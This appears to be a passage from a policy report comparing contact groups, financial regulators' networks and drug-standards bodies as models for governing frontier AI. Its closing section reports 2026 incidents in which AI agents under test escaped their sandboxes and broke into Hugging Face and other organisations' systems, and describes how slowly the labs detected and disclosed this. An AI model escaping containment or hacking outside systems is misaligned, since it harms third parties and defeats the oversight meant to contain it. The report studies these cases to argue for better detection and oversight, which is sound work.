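The group was no longer active after mid-1982, and Namibia became independent only in 1990. The breakthrough came in 1988, when American mediators persuaded South Africa, Angola and Cuba to link Namibia's independence to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. By then the war had become expensive for all three, and Moscow and Washington were cooperating. The elections still followed Resolution 435, so the group deserves credit for the settlement's terms but little for its timing.

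The Contact Group on the former Yugoslavia began two years into the war in Bosnia, after several European and UN peace plans had failed. The outside powers disagreed about whom to blame and whether to use force. According to Whitfield, they formed the group partly to bypass the UN, and it let them settle their differences away from the publicity of the Security Council.

In July 1994 the Contact Group proposed a map that gave 51 per cent of Bosnia to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49 per cent to the Bosnian Serbs, who held about 70 per cent at the time and refused. The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in late 1995, used the same percentages. By then, Croatian and Bosnian government forces had retaken a lot of territory and NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb positions. The group supplied a formula that the outside powers already accepted, but it took military force to get the Bosnian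 Serbs to accept it.

The same governments had less success with Kosovo. In 2007 the UN's envoy, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, recommended independence under international supervision. Russia, a member of the group, rejected the recommendation, and Ahtisaari could do little about it. Whitfield concludes that the big powers in a contact group usually have to agree among themselves before anyone can solve the conflict, and that an outside mediator can rarely make them agree.

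### Stopping weapons at sea

In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the shipment continue because it had no clear legal ground to seize it. Five months later, President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its members agreed to search and stop suspected shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related parts where national and international law already allowed it. They joined because each could help without accepting new obligations or waiting for a treaty.

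More than 100 governments have since endorsed the principles, which makes the initiative much larger than a typical contact group. Its members have held dozens of exercises, and the United States has signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large merchant fleets to get quick permission to board their ships.

The number of weapons the initiative has stopped is harder to determine because governments keep most interceptions secret. American officials often cited as a success the *BBC China*, a ship diverted to Italy in October 2003 with centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. But John Wolf, a senior State Department official at the time, later said that the diversion was separate from the initiative. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States that had begun before the initiative existed.

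China never joined, which is a serious gap for an effort aimed largely at North Korea, and it has questioned whether the interceptions are legal. Governments could use a similar arrangement against smugglers of advanced AI chips, but they would learn little from it about what a lab was doing with chips it had bought legally.

### Shipowners, insurers and navies

Somalia had lacked an effective central government since 1991, and in 2008 pirates based there attacked over 100 ships and captured more than 40. They demanded million-dollar ransoms, and insurance on one of the world's busiest routes became almost unaffordable, as the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia (2009) noted in its founding statement. In December 2008 the Security Council encouraged governments, in Resolution 1851, to set up a mechanism for cooperation, and they met in New York four weeks later.

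China, Russia, India and the United States all attended the first meeting of the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia. Any country that piracy significantly affected could join, as could any country or international organisation able to make a tangible contribution. By mid-2013 the group had over 80 participating countries, organisations and industry groups, according to an American fact sheet, the Bureau of Political-Military Affairs' *Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia* (2013).

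Including the shipping industry was a major reason for creating a new group. *Towards a Maritime Security Architecture for the Western Indian Ocean* (Bueger, Larsen and Schätzlein, 2019), a review written for the group's members, found that no other global institution could bring in everyone who mattered, above all the shipping companies. Somalia's regional governments also took part, although they were not states.

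Most of the work took place in working groups.

| Working group | First convener | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | Naval coordination and information sharing |
| 2 | Denmark | The law on arresting, trying and imprisoning pirates |
| 3 | The United States | How merchant ships could protect themselves |
| 4 | Egypt | Diplomacy and public information |
| 5 (added in 2011) | Italy | Ransom money and the people who organised piracy |

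UN agencies supported several of these groups. The full meeting, or plenary, decided by consensus, while the working groups could only make recommendations, according to the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia's *Second Plenary Meeting of CGPCS*. Norway, Japan, Egypt, Singapore and others took turns chairing the plenaries. After 2013 each chair served for at least a year, giving it more time to follow up on decisions.

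In Lessons from Piracy's *Reflections on four years' work in the Contact Group* (2014), Donna Hopkins, an American official who helped start the group and later chaired it, described the plenaries as largely scripted. A small circle planned the agenda weeks ahead, and delegations settled most disputes over coffee or dinner. She still thought the final communiqués were useful, because an official could use one at home to persuade a parliament to change a law or pay for a prison.

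The founders had planned a small secretariat and asked other organisations to contribute to it. In practice, the United States informally acted as the secretariat, according to USCG Proceedings, a US Coast Guard journal. Hopkins's main advice to anyone starting a contact group is to work out the cost of a secretariat beforehand, because other governments won't pay for it. One advantage she saw in using her own government's staff, though, was that she could hire people without going through the UN's procedures.

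Informality also helped the piracy group handle a dispute over Cyprus. Turkey would not attend as an equal member beside Cyprus, and Greece, which has a huge merchant fleet, would not attend without Cyprus. The group solved this by calling everyone a "participant" instead of a "member". An AI group might need similar wording to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum already seats Taiwan and China together by calling its members "economies". But the piracy group never found a way to include Iran, whose navy had helped against the pirates, because other participants would not let it in.

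The companies' main contribution was a set of best management practices for ships near Somalia, such as registering with a naval centre, keeping up speed, posting extra lookouts and putting razor wire along the sides. Shipping, cargo and insurance organisations adopted them. The insurers' support mattered because they could charge more for a ship that ignored the practices.

Industry and governments did not always agree. At first, many shipping companies and several European governments opposed private armed guards, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, spoke out against their use. As the companies changed their minds, at least six European governments changed their laws and the agency became neutral on the issue.

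The longest argument was over the "high-risk area", which the industry drew to show where ships should take precautions. Egypt, India, Oman and Saudi Arabia complained that it drove shipping away from their coasts and wanted the group to make the industry redraw it. Hopkins refused because the group had no power to overrule the companies' assessment of their own risks. Governments could face the same problem with the jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting.

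### How much did the piracy group achieve?

The International Maritime Bureau, a branch of the International Chamber of Commerce, counts the pirate attacks that shipowners and captains report. Its annual count of attacks by Somali pirates rose for three years after the contact group started, then fell sharply.

| Year | Attacks | Ships hijacked | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
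| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 217 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 2014 | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Other counts differ in detail. HuffPost's *No Time for Complacency*, published before a 2014 plenary, gives seven attacks and no hijackings for 2013, but it shows the same collapse.

The table shows that hijackings fell by over 40 per cent between 2010 and 2011 while attacks rose, so ships had become harder to capture before pirates cut back their attacks. This fits the spread of guards, self-protection and naval patrols better than a change in attitudes in Somalia, though such a change may have helped reduce attacks in 2012.

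Bueger (2015), in *Learning from piracy*, discusses four common explanations for the decline. The contact group's share in each was different.

Hopkins said in 2013 that pirates had never hijacked a ship with armed guards. Pirates probably also chose easier targets, so this record may slightly overstate how well guards worked, but the evidence for them is strong. The evidence that the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia deserves credit for ships' self-protection is weaker. Its *Communique* (2010) listed the best management practices among the group's achievements, but its founding statement had praised the industry for already adopting them. The group did help to revise and spread the practices, and it gave companies a place to argue for guards.

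**Naval patrols.** The EU, NATO and an American-led coalition had sent warships before the group first met. China, India and Russia sent their own. The navies arranged most of their daily cooperation at separate meetings in Bahrain, and the group's naval working group later acknowledged that other bodies did much of its work. The group helped mainly by keeping governments willing to pay for the ships.

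The group's best claim to have changed something is its work on prosecution. Navies often released captured pirates because no country wanted to try them. In the Danish-led working group, lawyers compared their countries' laws and worked out how a warship could hand suspects to a court in Kenya or Seychelles. A trust fund helped with the costs. *Prosecuting Pirates* (Guilfoyle, 2013), an account by a lawyer who took part, presents the working group as a way to coordinate prosecutions when no single authority was in charge. By 2013, 21 countries were holding 1,148 convicted or suspected pirates.

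Coastal communities grew tired of the pirates and began to drive them out. The group deserves little credit for this, since Hopkins insisted that its job was to contain piracy, not to fix Somalia.

The US Department of State credited the decline "in part" to the group, which seems fair. Nobody can precisely separate the effects of the four causes, because all four grew stronger in the same few years. The dates suggest that ships and navies caused most of the decline and that the group made it easier for them to continue their efforts.

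Bueger warned that piracy could return, because navies would leave and shipowners would stop paying for guards while the poverty and weak policing ashore remained. NATO ended its mission in December 2016, and incidents roughly doubled the next year. In December 2023, when many warships were responding to attacks from Yemen in the Red Sea, Somali pirates captured the bulk carrier *Ruen* and held it for three months.

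After its success, the group had trouble deciding what to do next. Bueger and colleagues describe a 2016 consultation on three options: covering other crimes, covering other regions, or handing its work to other bodies. Each option had supporters, and because decisions required consensus, the participants mostly kept the group as it was. By 2019 the remaining working groups were inactive. The participants later widened the group's scope to illicit activity at sea in general.

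### When do contact groups succeed?

The research suggests that contact groups work better when they have few members, a shared interest, leverage over the parties and a link to a formal body. The first three conditions come mainly from Whitfield, who studied "groups of friends", in which a few governments support a mediator without leading the talks. Applying her findings to groups of great powers therefore requires some care.

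The most successful groups of friends had between four and six members. One on Angola grew to about 20 and became too unwieldy to do much beyond sharing information. The piracy group succeeded with more members, but it began with 24 governments and did its detailed work in smaller groups. Hopkins doubted that it would have succeeded if it had started with 90 participants.

Frontier AI should suit a small group because only a few governments host the leading labs. The Paris Call had few government signatories, but neither the United States nor China was among them. The New Delhi declaration included both countries but contained no concrete commitments. A group of five or six governments, including the United States, China and a few with strong testing institutes such as Britain and Singapore, would fit the research on contact groups better than either agreement.

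A shared interest in settling the conflict matters more than the size of the group. Whitfield considers it essential that members put a settlement above their other goals, and she gives examples of groups whose members did not. France, Spain, Russia, Britain and the United States formed a group on Western Sahara but were divided over self-determination, and some cared more about good relations with Morocco. They managed the issue in the Security Council for years without helping to resolve it. Russia belonged to the friends of Georgia until it went to war with Georgia in 2008.

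Governments' interests in frontier AI overlap on some subjects and conflict on others. Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants a terrorist to build a pathogen with a model's help, just as no one at the piracy meetings wanted pirates to succeed, so a contact group on criminal and terrorist misuse could plausibly work. A group on how fast to develop the models would be more like the one on Western Sahara, because the two governments are rivals.

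The Namibia group had leverage over South Africa but gave up much of it by promising to veto sanctions. In Bosnia, NATO's aircraft provided leverage that the diplomats lacked. A government has a great deal of power over its own AI labs, as the order against Fable 5 showed, but nobody has comparable power over the American or Chinese government. Washington's chip restrictions have given China more reason to distrust the United States than to accept limits on its labs.

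Insurers gave the piracy group another kind of leverage, and they might do the same for an AI group by charging lower premiums to labs that let independent evaluators in. AI risk would be harder to price, because there have been few serious AI incidents, whereas marine insurers had hundreds of attacks to learn from by 2011. The worst imaginable AI incident could also cost more than any insurer could pay.

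*Informal Groups of States and the UN Security Council* (Prantl 2005) argues that solving a diplomatic problem and making the solution legitimate have become separate jobs, with informal groups increasingly doing the first and the Security Council the second. For Namibia, for example, five governments wrote the plan and the Council adopted it as the UN's own. For Somalia, the Council let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somali waters with the government's consent, a permission the contact group could not have given.

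A contact group needs the UN Security Council's approval mainly when it wants authority over others. The Ukraine Defence Contact Group, which coordinates military aid, was formed in April 2022, while Russia's veto kept the Council from acting. It has 57 member states and the EU, according to Biedermann and Stephen in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*. Its members can work without the Council's approval because they are giving away their own weapons. Similarly, testing institutes can compare results without a resolution, but inspectors could not enter an unwilling country's data centre without much stronger authority.

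The Council could also encourage willing states to form a group on AI and ask for regular reports, as it did for piracy. That would require no new organisation, but the United States, which has rejected any new structure for governing AI globally, could veto the resolution.

In *The UN Security Council and Informal Groups of States*, Prantl (2006) argues that informal groups can improve the Security Council's work if they balance efficiency with openness and accountability. In *An inconvenient truth*, Prantl (2008) opposes a proposed "concert of democracies" because sharply dividing democracies from other states would make agreement on global problems harder. The forum that Altman proposed at Évian would create a similar division if it admitted only democracies.

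### Why AI is a harder problem

Contact groups usually deal with other parties' conflicts. The five Western governments wanted South Africa to leave Namibia, and the piracy group wanted Somali gangs to stop seizing ships. In frontier AI, the governments with the most influence would have to restrain their own companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Namibia case is discouraging because the five governments refused to impose economic sanctions, the one step that would have required a sacrifice from them.

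AI labs are also in a different position from shipowners, who were the pirates' victims and wanted almost anything that would stop piracy. A lab is sometimes a victim, for example when someone steals a model's weights or tricks the model into helping with a cyberattack, and then its interests are close to a shipowner's. But a lab also creates risks, and it can lose customers by reducing them.

Ships are also much easier to watch than training runs. Most large merchant ships broadcast their position, and a crew under attack calls for help. Owners sometimes kept quiet about a failed attack to avoid delays or higher premiums, but a missing tanker was hard to hide. The piracy group could therefore see within months whether its measures were working. If a model misbehaves inside a data centre without reaching anyone else's computers, the lab's staff may be the only people who know.

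## What do regulators' informal networks show?

A bank's bad loans are also hard to see from outside, so most governments give a supervisor the legal power to examine a bank's books, make it raise more money and, if necessary, close it. That power stops at the border, but large banks operate in many countries. Since the 1970s, supervisors have dealt with this through informal networks, where they agree on common rules without a treaty and then enact them at home. Regulators of medicines and mergers, and officials who fight money laundering, have built similar networks.

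### The Basel Committee

On 26 June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks that day but never received the dollars they were owed in New York. By the end of the year the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Committee's 1975 Concordat set out which country's supervisor was responsible for a bank that operated abroad. According to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), the Committee had no power to enforce anything and hoped to bring national laws closer together through guidelines its members agreed on by consensus.

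Under the Basel Committee's charter, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments. Supervisors draft a standard, publish it for banks and others to comment on, and settle the final text by consensus. Each member then has to put the standard into national law or regulation. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* notes that many countries outside the Committee adopt the standards too.

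The best-known standards concern capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Under the 1988 accord, an international bank needed capital worth at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while $100 million in home mortgages counted at half its value and required $4 million.

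Capital is expensive, so a bank that holds less of it can lend more cheaply. A government that raised its capital requirement alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage, much like a government that delays its lab's release while a rival goes ahead. The United States and Britain avoided this by agreeing on a joint standard in January 1987. Foreign banks had reason to fear that they would have to meet it to operate in New York or London, so other governments had a strong incentive to negotiate. The Committee reached its accord in 1988, 14 years after it was founded.

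Adoption is hard to measure. The Basel Committee agreed on the last parts of Basel III, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, in December 2017, and they were due to take effect in January 2023. The first three rows below come from the Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* and the last from *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*.

| Standard | Share of member jurisdictions with the rules in effect, autumn 2025 |
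|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and a limit on how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement | Around 80% |
| Losses on derivatives when the other party's credit worsens | Nearly 70% |
| Market risk, meaning losses on trading | Nearly 40% |
| All the revised standards, in full | About a third |

The 80 per cent figure that a supporter of the Committee might quote and the one-third figure that a critic might quote are both correct. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the central-bank governors who oversee the Committee gave a figure of about 75 per cent, which included countries that were only about to implement the standards.

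The most important country to fall behind schedule is the United States, where several of the world's largest banks are based. American regulators published new proposals only on 19 March 2026, more than eight years after the agreement, partly because they thought their existing rules went further than Basel required, as Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* explains. Delay in one country also leads others to delay. The EU brought in most of the package in 2025 but postponed the market-risk rules to 2027 so that its banks would not face tougher requirements than their American competitors.

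Members also review one another's rules. Supervisors from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text, give them one of four grades and publish the result. Britain received the second-highest grade on two standards in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that the reviews have found 98 flaws in national rules and that members have dealt with most of them. But a determined member can ignore a bad grade. Reviewers judged the EU "materially non-compliant" in 2014, and a decade later it still had one of the exemptions they had criticised, which covers banks' derivatives with ordinary companies.

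### Blacklists and the Financial Action Task Force

A bad review can harm a country much more at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 leaders founded the FATF in Paris in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. Within a year it published 40 recommendations, including that banks should identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former G20 sherpa, uses the FATF as evidence that governments can create a body quickly when they concentrate on the problem and what the body has to do.

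The FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries compares national laws with the recommendations, then visits for about two weeks to see whether the laws work in practice, such as whether prosecutors bring cases and banks report suspicious customers. The evaluated country can dispute the draft before all the members discuss it. If the results are poor, the country usually has a year to improve. After that, the members can put it on a public "grey list" and agree on a plan for getting off the list. A separate blacklist covers the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran.

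The FATF can't fine anyone, but listing hurts a country because foreign banks treat customers from that country as riskier, ask more questions, delay payments or close accounts. EU law strengthens the effect by requiring European banks to make extra checks on countries the EU considers high-risk, and the EU's list largely follows the FATF's.

Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, studied 89 emerging and developing economies and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Countries are often listed when they have other problems that would deter investors anyway, so this estimate may overstate the effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) studied payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received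 up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments but sent about as many as before. Governments do take the threat of listing seriously. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

Non-members had good reason to complain about how this system began. In 2000 the FATF's members named 15 countries and territories as "non-cooperative", and the next year they added eight more. Many were small islands with offshore banks, such as Nauru and Dominica, and none had helped write the rules used to judge them. The FATF has since worked with regional bodies that bring in around 200 jurisdictions. It has also listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But only about 40 members make the final decisions, and the FATF has been lenient with the most powerful of them. In 2016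 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never listed it.

Laws also achieve less than intended when countries don't use them well. In 2022 the FATF's own review found that most countries had passed the required laws but were much weaker at using them, for instance to convict launderers or seize their money. A network on frontier AI could easily have the same problem if it counted how many governments had a testing law rather than how many dangerous models the tests had caught.

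### Drug companies beside drug regulators

Banks only comment on Basel drafts, but drug companies have taken part in negotiating their industry's standards since April 1990, when regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). At the time, each region's regulators required slightly different evidence that a medicine was safe, so companies repeated expensive studies, sometimes killing more animals, and learned little that was new.

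An ICH guideline goes through five steps, after the members have approved a short paper that explains the problem.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists from regulators and companies draft a technical document | The scientists, by consensus |
| 2a | Members confirm that there is enough scientific agreement to continue | Regulators and industry associations |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline | Regulators only |
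| 3 | Each regulator consults the public at home, and the scientists revise the draft | Regulators' experts approve the revised text |
| 4 | Members adopt the guideline | Regulators only |
| 5 | The guideline enters national rules | Each regulator, under its own law |

Company scientists can influence nearly every sentence of a guideline, but their associations have no vote on its adoption. Labs that want to co-write AI standards could work on the same terms.

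The total savings are hard to add up, but some of their sources are easy to describe. At their first conference, in 1991, the participants agreed to cut the longest routine toxicity study in rodents from 12 months to six and to abandon the traditional LD50 test, which finds the dose that kills half the animals. In 2000 they settled on the Common Technical Document, a standard order for the evidence in an application. A company could then send largely the same file to the American, Japanese and European regulators, instead of paying staff to rearrange many thousands of pages for each.

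The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that some of these savings compromised safety. They said regulators had accepted shorter animal studies without enough evidence that they would catch the same harms, and had presented a commercial gain as scientific progress. Regulators had reviewed past studies and concluded that the second six months rarely revealed anything important in rodents. That is a reasonable defence, but such a review is likely to miss rare harms.

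The way ICH was organised gave critics more grounds for complaint. The drug industry's international federation ran the secretariat for 25 years. Patients, generic drug makers and regulators from poorer countries were not among the founders, although many of those regulators later felt pressure to adopt the guidelines.

In October 2015 ICH became an association under Swiss law. This required no treaty, because Swiss law lets a group create an association by adopting written articles. ICH gained legal personality, its own secretariat and an assembly that new members could join. Brazil and South Korea joined in 2016 and China in 2017. A regulator that wants to join must first attend meetings and implement several basic guidelines, so members have shown some commitment before they get a vote.

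### A network with almost no staff

The International Competition Network spends much less on administration. Competition agencies from 14 jurisdictions launched it in October 2001, three months after the European Commission blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell that American officials had been willing to allow. It now has over 130 member agencies but no headquarters or permanent secretariat. The agencies lend their own employees to working groups, which meet mostly by phone and video, and a different member hosts the conference each year. Private lawyers and economists advise the groups but don't vote.

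The network's most useful work is on procedure. It recommends, for example, that a country ask companies to report a merger only if the deal has a real connection to that country. Many members changed their laws or forms to match, because this saved work for them as well as for companies. The network doesn't decide cases, and its members can still disagree about a merger like General Electric's. NAAIMES, the nearest AI equivalent, also relies on borrowed staff and concentrates on method. But competition agencies can go to court to stop a merger, or in some countries block it themselves, while most testing institutes cannot stop the release of a model.

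### The Financial Stability Board meets frontier AI

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of the other financial networks, including the Basel Committee. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and has a secretariat in Basel (FSB, 2026). It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Like ICH, it is a Swiss association that was not created by treaty.

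The Board had to consider frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos showed how quickly AI could find weaknesses in software. Claims Journal reported that officials worried financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to the model. Some major regulators were relying on second-hand information about it, although it could threaten their banks. Tiff Macklem, who heads the Bank of Canada and the Board's committee on risks, said the Board would gather what its members knew and share it.

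Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Board, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central-bank governors on 31 August, before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern, because frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and undermine confidence across the financial system. He wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, after a serious attack, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). He also worried about the technology suppliers that many banks share.

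Bailey also said that many countries still had no safeguards for the development and release of advanced models, and that closing these gaps should be a global priority, as reported in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. But the finance ministers who received his letter do not usually supervise AI labs, and the Board promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate and expertise.

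A month later Bailey said governments should start with rigorous tests before and after a model's deployment, learn from incidents and near misses, and then establish "credible points of intervention". He thought a more formal framework might emerge over time but said regulation was not the right place to start, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). Bank supervision developed in roughly this order, with the Concordat coming 13 years before the capital accord. His plan is weakest on intervention, because an official who finds a dangerous model needs some legal power to act.

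The Board's own AI guidance is more limited. In June it published 12 draft practices for banks and other financial firms that use AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) points out that the practices were not designed to directly address risks from frontier models. A Singaporean official led the work in what Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called a very compressed timeframe.

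The final version, published on 15 October, warned that some advanced models could increase the speed and scale of cyberattacks. The Board also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and instead told banks that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways (PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). A treaty body could hardly have revised its advice within a few months. Safe adoption of AI will stay on the Board's agenda in 2027, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

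### Carney's technology stability board

Mark Carney, a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, told Bloomberg in September that it would make sense to create a "technology stability board" modelled on it, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). In June, after the US export order shut off Anthropic's newest models, he had compared the world's dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

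Mastercard, SoftBank, IBM and other companies had earlier asked the G7 for a Data and Technology Forum on the same model, according to The Living Library. The forum would recommend ways to coordinate policy without writing firm rules.

Carney and his ministers have described the new board's work in several ways. Reporter.gr says it would help set rules and limits. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Carney proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Canada has not yet said who would belong to the board, who would pay for it or how its members would make decisions.

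Solomon's version would also differ from the Financial Stability Board, which it is supposed to copy, by doing evaluations itself. The Financial Stability Board leaves bank inspections to national supervisors, compares their work, looks for gaps and reports to the G20. A technology board that evaluated models would need its own engineers and access to unreleased models. Washington has been reluctant to allow such access even for Britain's testing institute.

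An AI body modeled more closely on the Financial Stability Board would leave testing to national institutes. It could review how well each government supervises its labs. The Board also publishes an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and those banks have to hold extra capital. The AI body could publish a similar list of developers that many hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, which would address the concern that Carney raised in June.

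While Carney was chairman, the Financial Stability Board helped to introduce the legal entity identifier, a code that shows exactly which company is behind a financial transaction, and set up a foundation to run the system, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. Similar codes for AI models would let officials in two countries see that their incident reports concerned the same model. Rivals could agree to such codes quite easily because the codes wouldn't restrict what anyone does.

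The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also has trouble getting its members to keep their commitments. In a review for the G20, the FSB (2025) found that governments had not carried out the agreed financial reforms fully, promptly or consistently. These governments had just lived through a financial crisis and already had supervisors with strong legal powers.

Carney's largest obstacle is the United States. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Carney has also approached the other leading power, China. He met Xi Jinping on 17 November, and Canada said afterwards that the two had agreed to strengthen cooperation, but named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon said the board had become more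 urgent. When reporters asked whether it would definitely be set up, he said only that Canada was working with its allies (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026).

### What frontier AI has and lacks

The Basel Committee and ICH's most important strength was that their members could enforce agreed standards in their own countries. A drug regulator that belongs to ICH, for example, can refuse to approve a medicine that has not undergone the agreed tests. Few officials who work on frontier AI have comparable authority. The EU is the main exception, because its AI Act lets it demand access to models. The US government's June order against Anthropic relied on export controls rather than a safety standard. A new international board would not give testers domestic authority, which parliaments and Congress would have to grant first.

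Frontier AI does better on shared expertise. Bank supervisors could reach consensus partly because they had similar training and worried about the same failures. AI testers also read the same research, use similar tools and meet at the same conferences, and the joint tests have shown they can work through technical disagreements. But their profession is very young. It doesn't have centuries of failures to study, as bank examiners do, and testers still disagree about how to measure whether an agent is safe. Many of the best-qualified people work for the labs or used to, which helps an institute understand a model but may make outsiders doubt its independence.

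Market pressure to comply is what AI standards most lack. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) observes that the FATF's and Basel Committee's standards were not really voluntary, because countries and banks that ignored them faced consequences, and argues that an AI standard needs similar consequences. The market now mostly rewards the lab that releases first. A public list of countries with weak AI rules would change little, because most countries have no frontier lab and the United States could probably tolerate the embarrassment, as it did over company ownership.

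Large customers could put more pressure on labs than a list of countries could. Banks buy a lot of AI, and their supervisors already have the power to tell them which risks to control. If supervisors in the Financial Stability Board's member countries expected banks to use only frontier models that an independent institute had tested, a lab that refused the tests would lose some of its richest customers. The supervisors wouldn't need authority over the lab. But if too few models qualified, the rule could push every bank towards the same two or three suppliers and create the dependence that worries Carney.

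The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board were both created in response to crises. The agent break-ins of summer 2026 were a smaller crisis for AI. They brought labs to the Security Council and led to several new texts, but nobody lost their savings or job because of the break-ins, as millions did after 2008. A crisis may not be necessary, though. ICH began because duplicate studies were expensive, and labs that face different tests in each market have a similar reason to want common ones. A crisis also doesn't guarantee speed. The Basel Committee needed 14 years to agree on its first capital rule. It was already more than three decades old in 2008, although the Brookings article dates it to the years after that.

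## Can an informal body act fast enough in an AI emergency?

Networks of regulators take years to agree on a rule, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were finished in five days. In an emergency that short, someone has to detect the incident, decide whom to tell, check the report, agree on a response and inform the public. An informal body is much better suited to some of these tasks than to others.

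Two cases from 2026 show where an informal body can help. In the spring and summer, AI agents that labs were testing left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Detecting an incident

The labs were measuring how well their models could hack, and the models were supposed to stay inside closed environments.

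| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Models under test had reached the open internet |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face, law enforcement and the public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but nobody knew whose |
| About 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in their first conversation | The agent was OpenAI's |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's role |
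| 23–24 July | Anthropic | Its models had entered three organisations' systems, the earliest in April |
| 30 July | The public | Anthropic's three incidents |
| August | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January |
| 23 September | The public | An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June |

The May date comes from OpenAI's report, which Metz and Stone summarise in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The FBI heard about the break-in before OpenAI realised it was responsible, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not name them. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

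OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Within three days it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026). BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had known about them. A warning from one lab can therefore help another find its own incidents quickly, without the need for a law.

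But the warning came late. OpenAI's team had noticed models reaching the internet more than six weeks before the break-in, and the company later admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signals. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that it had received no useful warning through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

Members of an informal body also can't share incidents they haven't noticed. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said that Anthropic had found its incidents because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous hacking by AI is (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). Only a government with the legal power to inspect a lab's records can search for incidents that the lab has missed or would rather not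 find.

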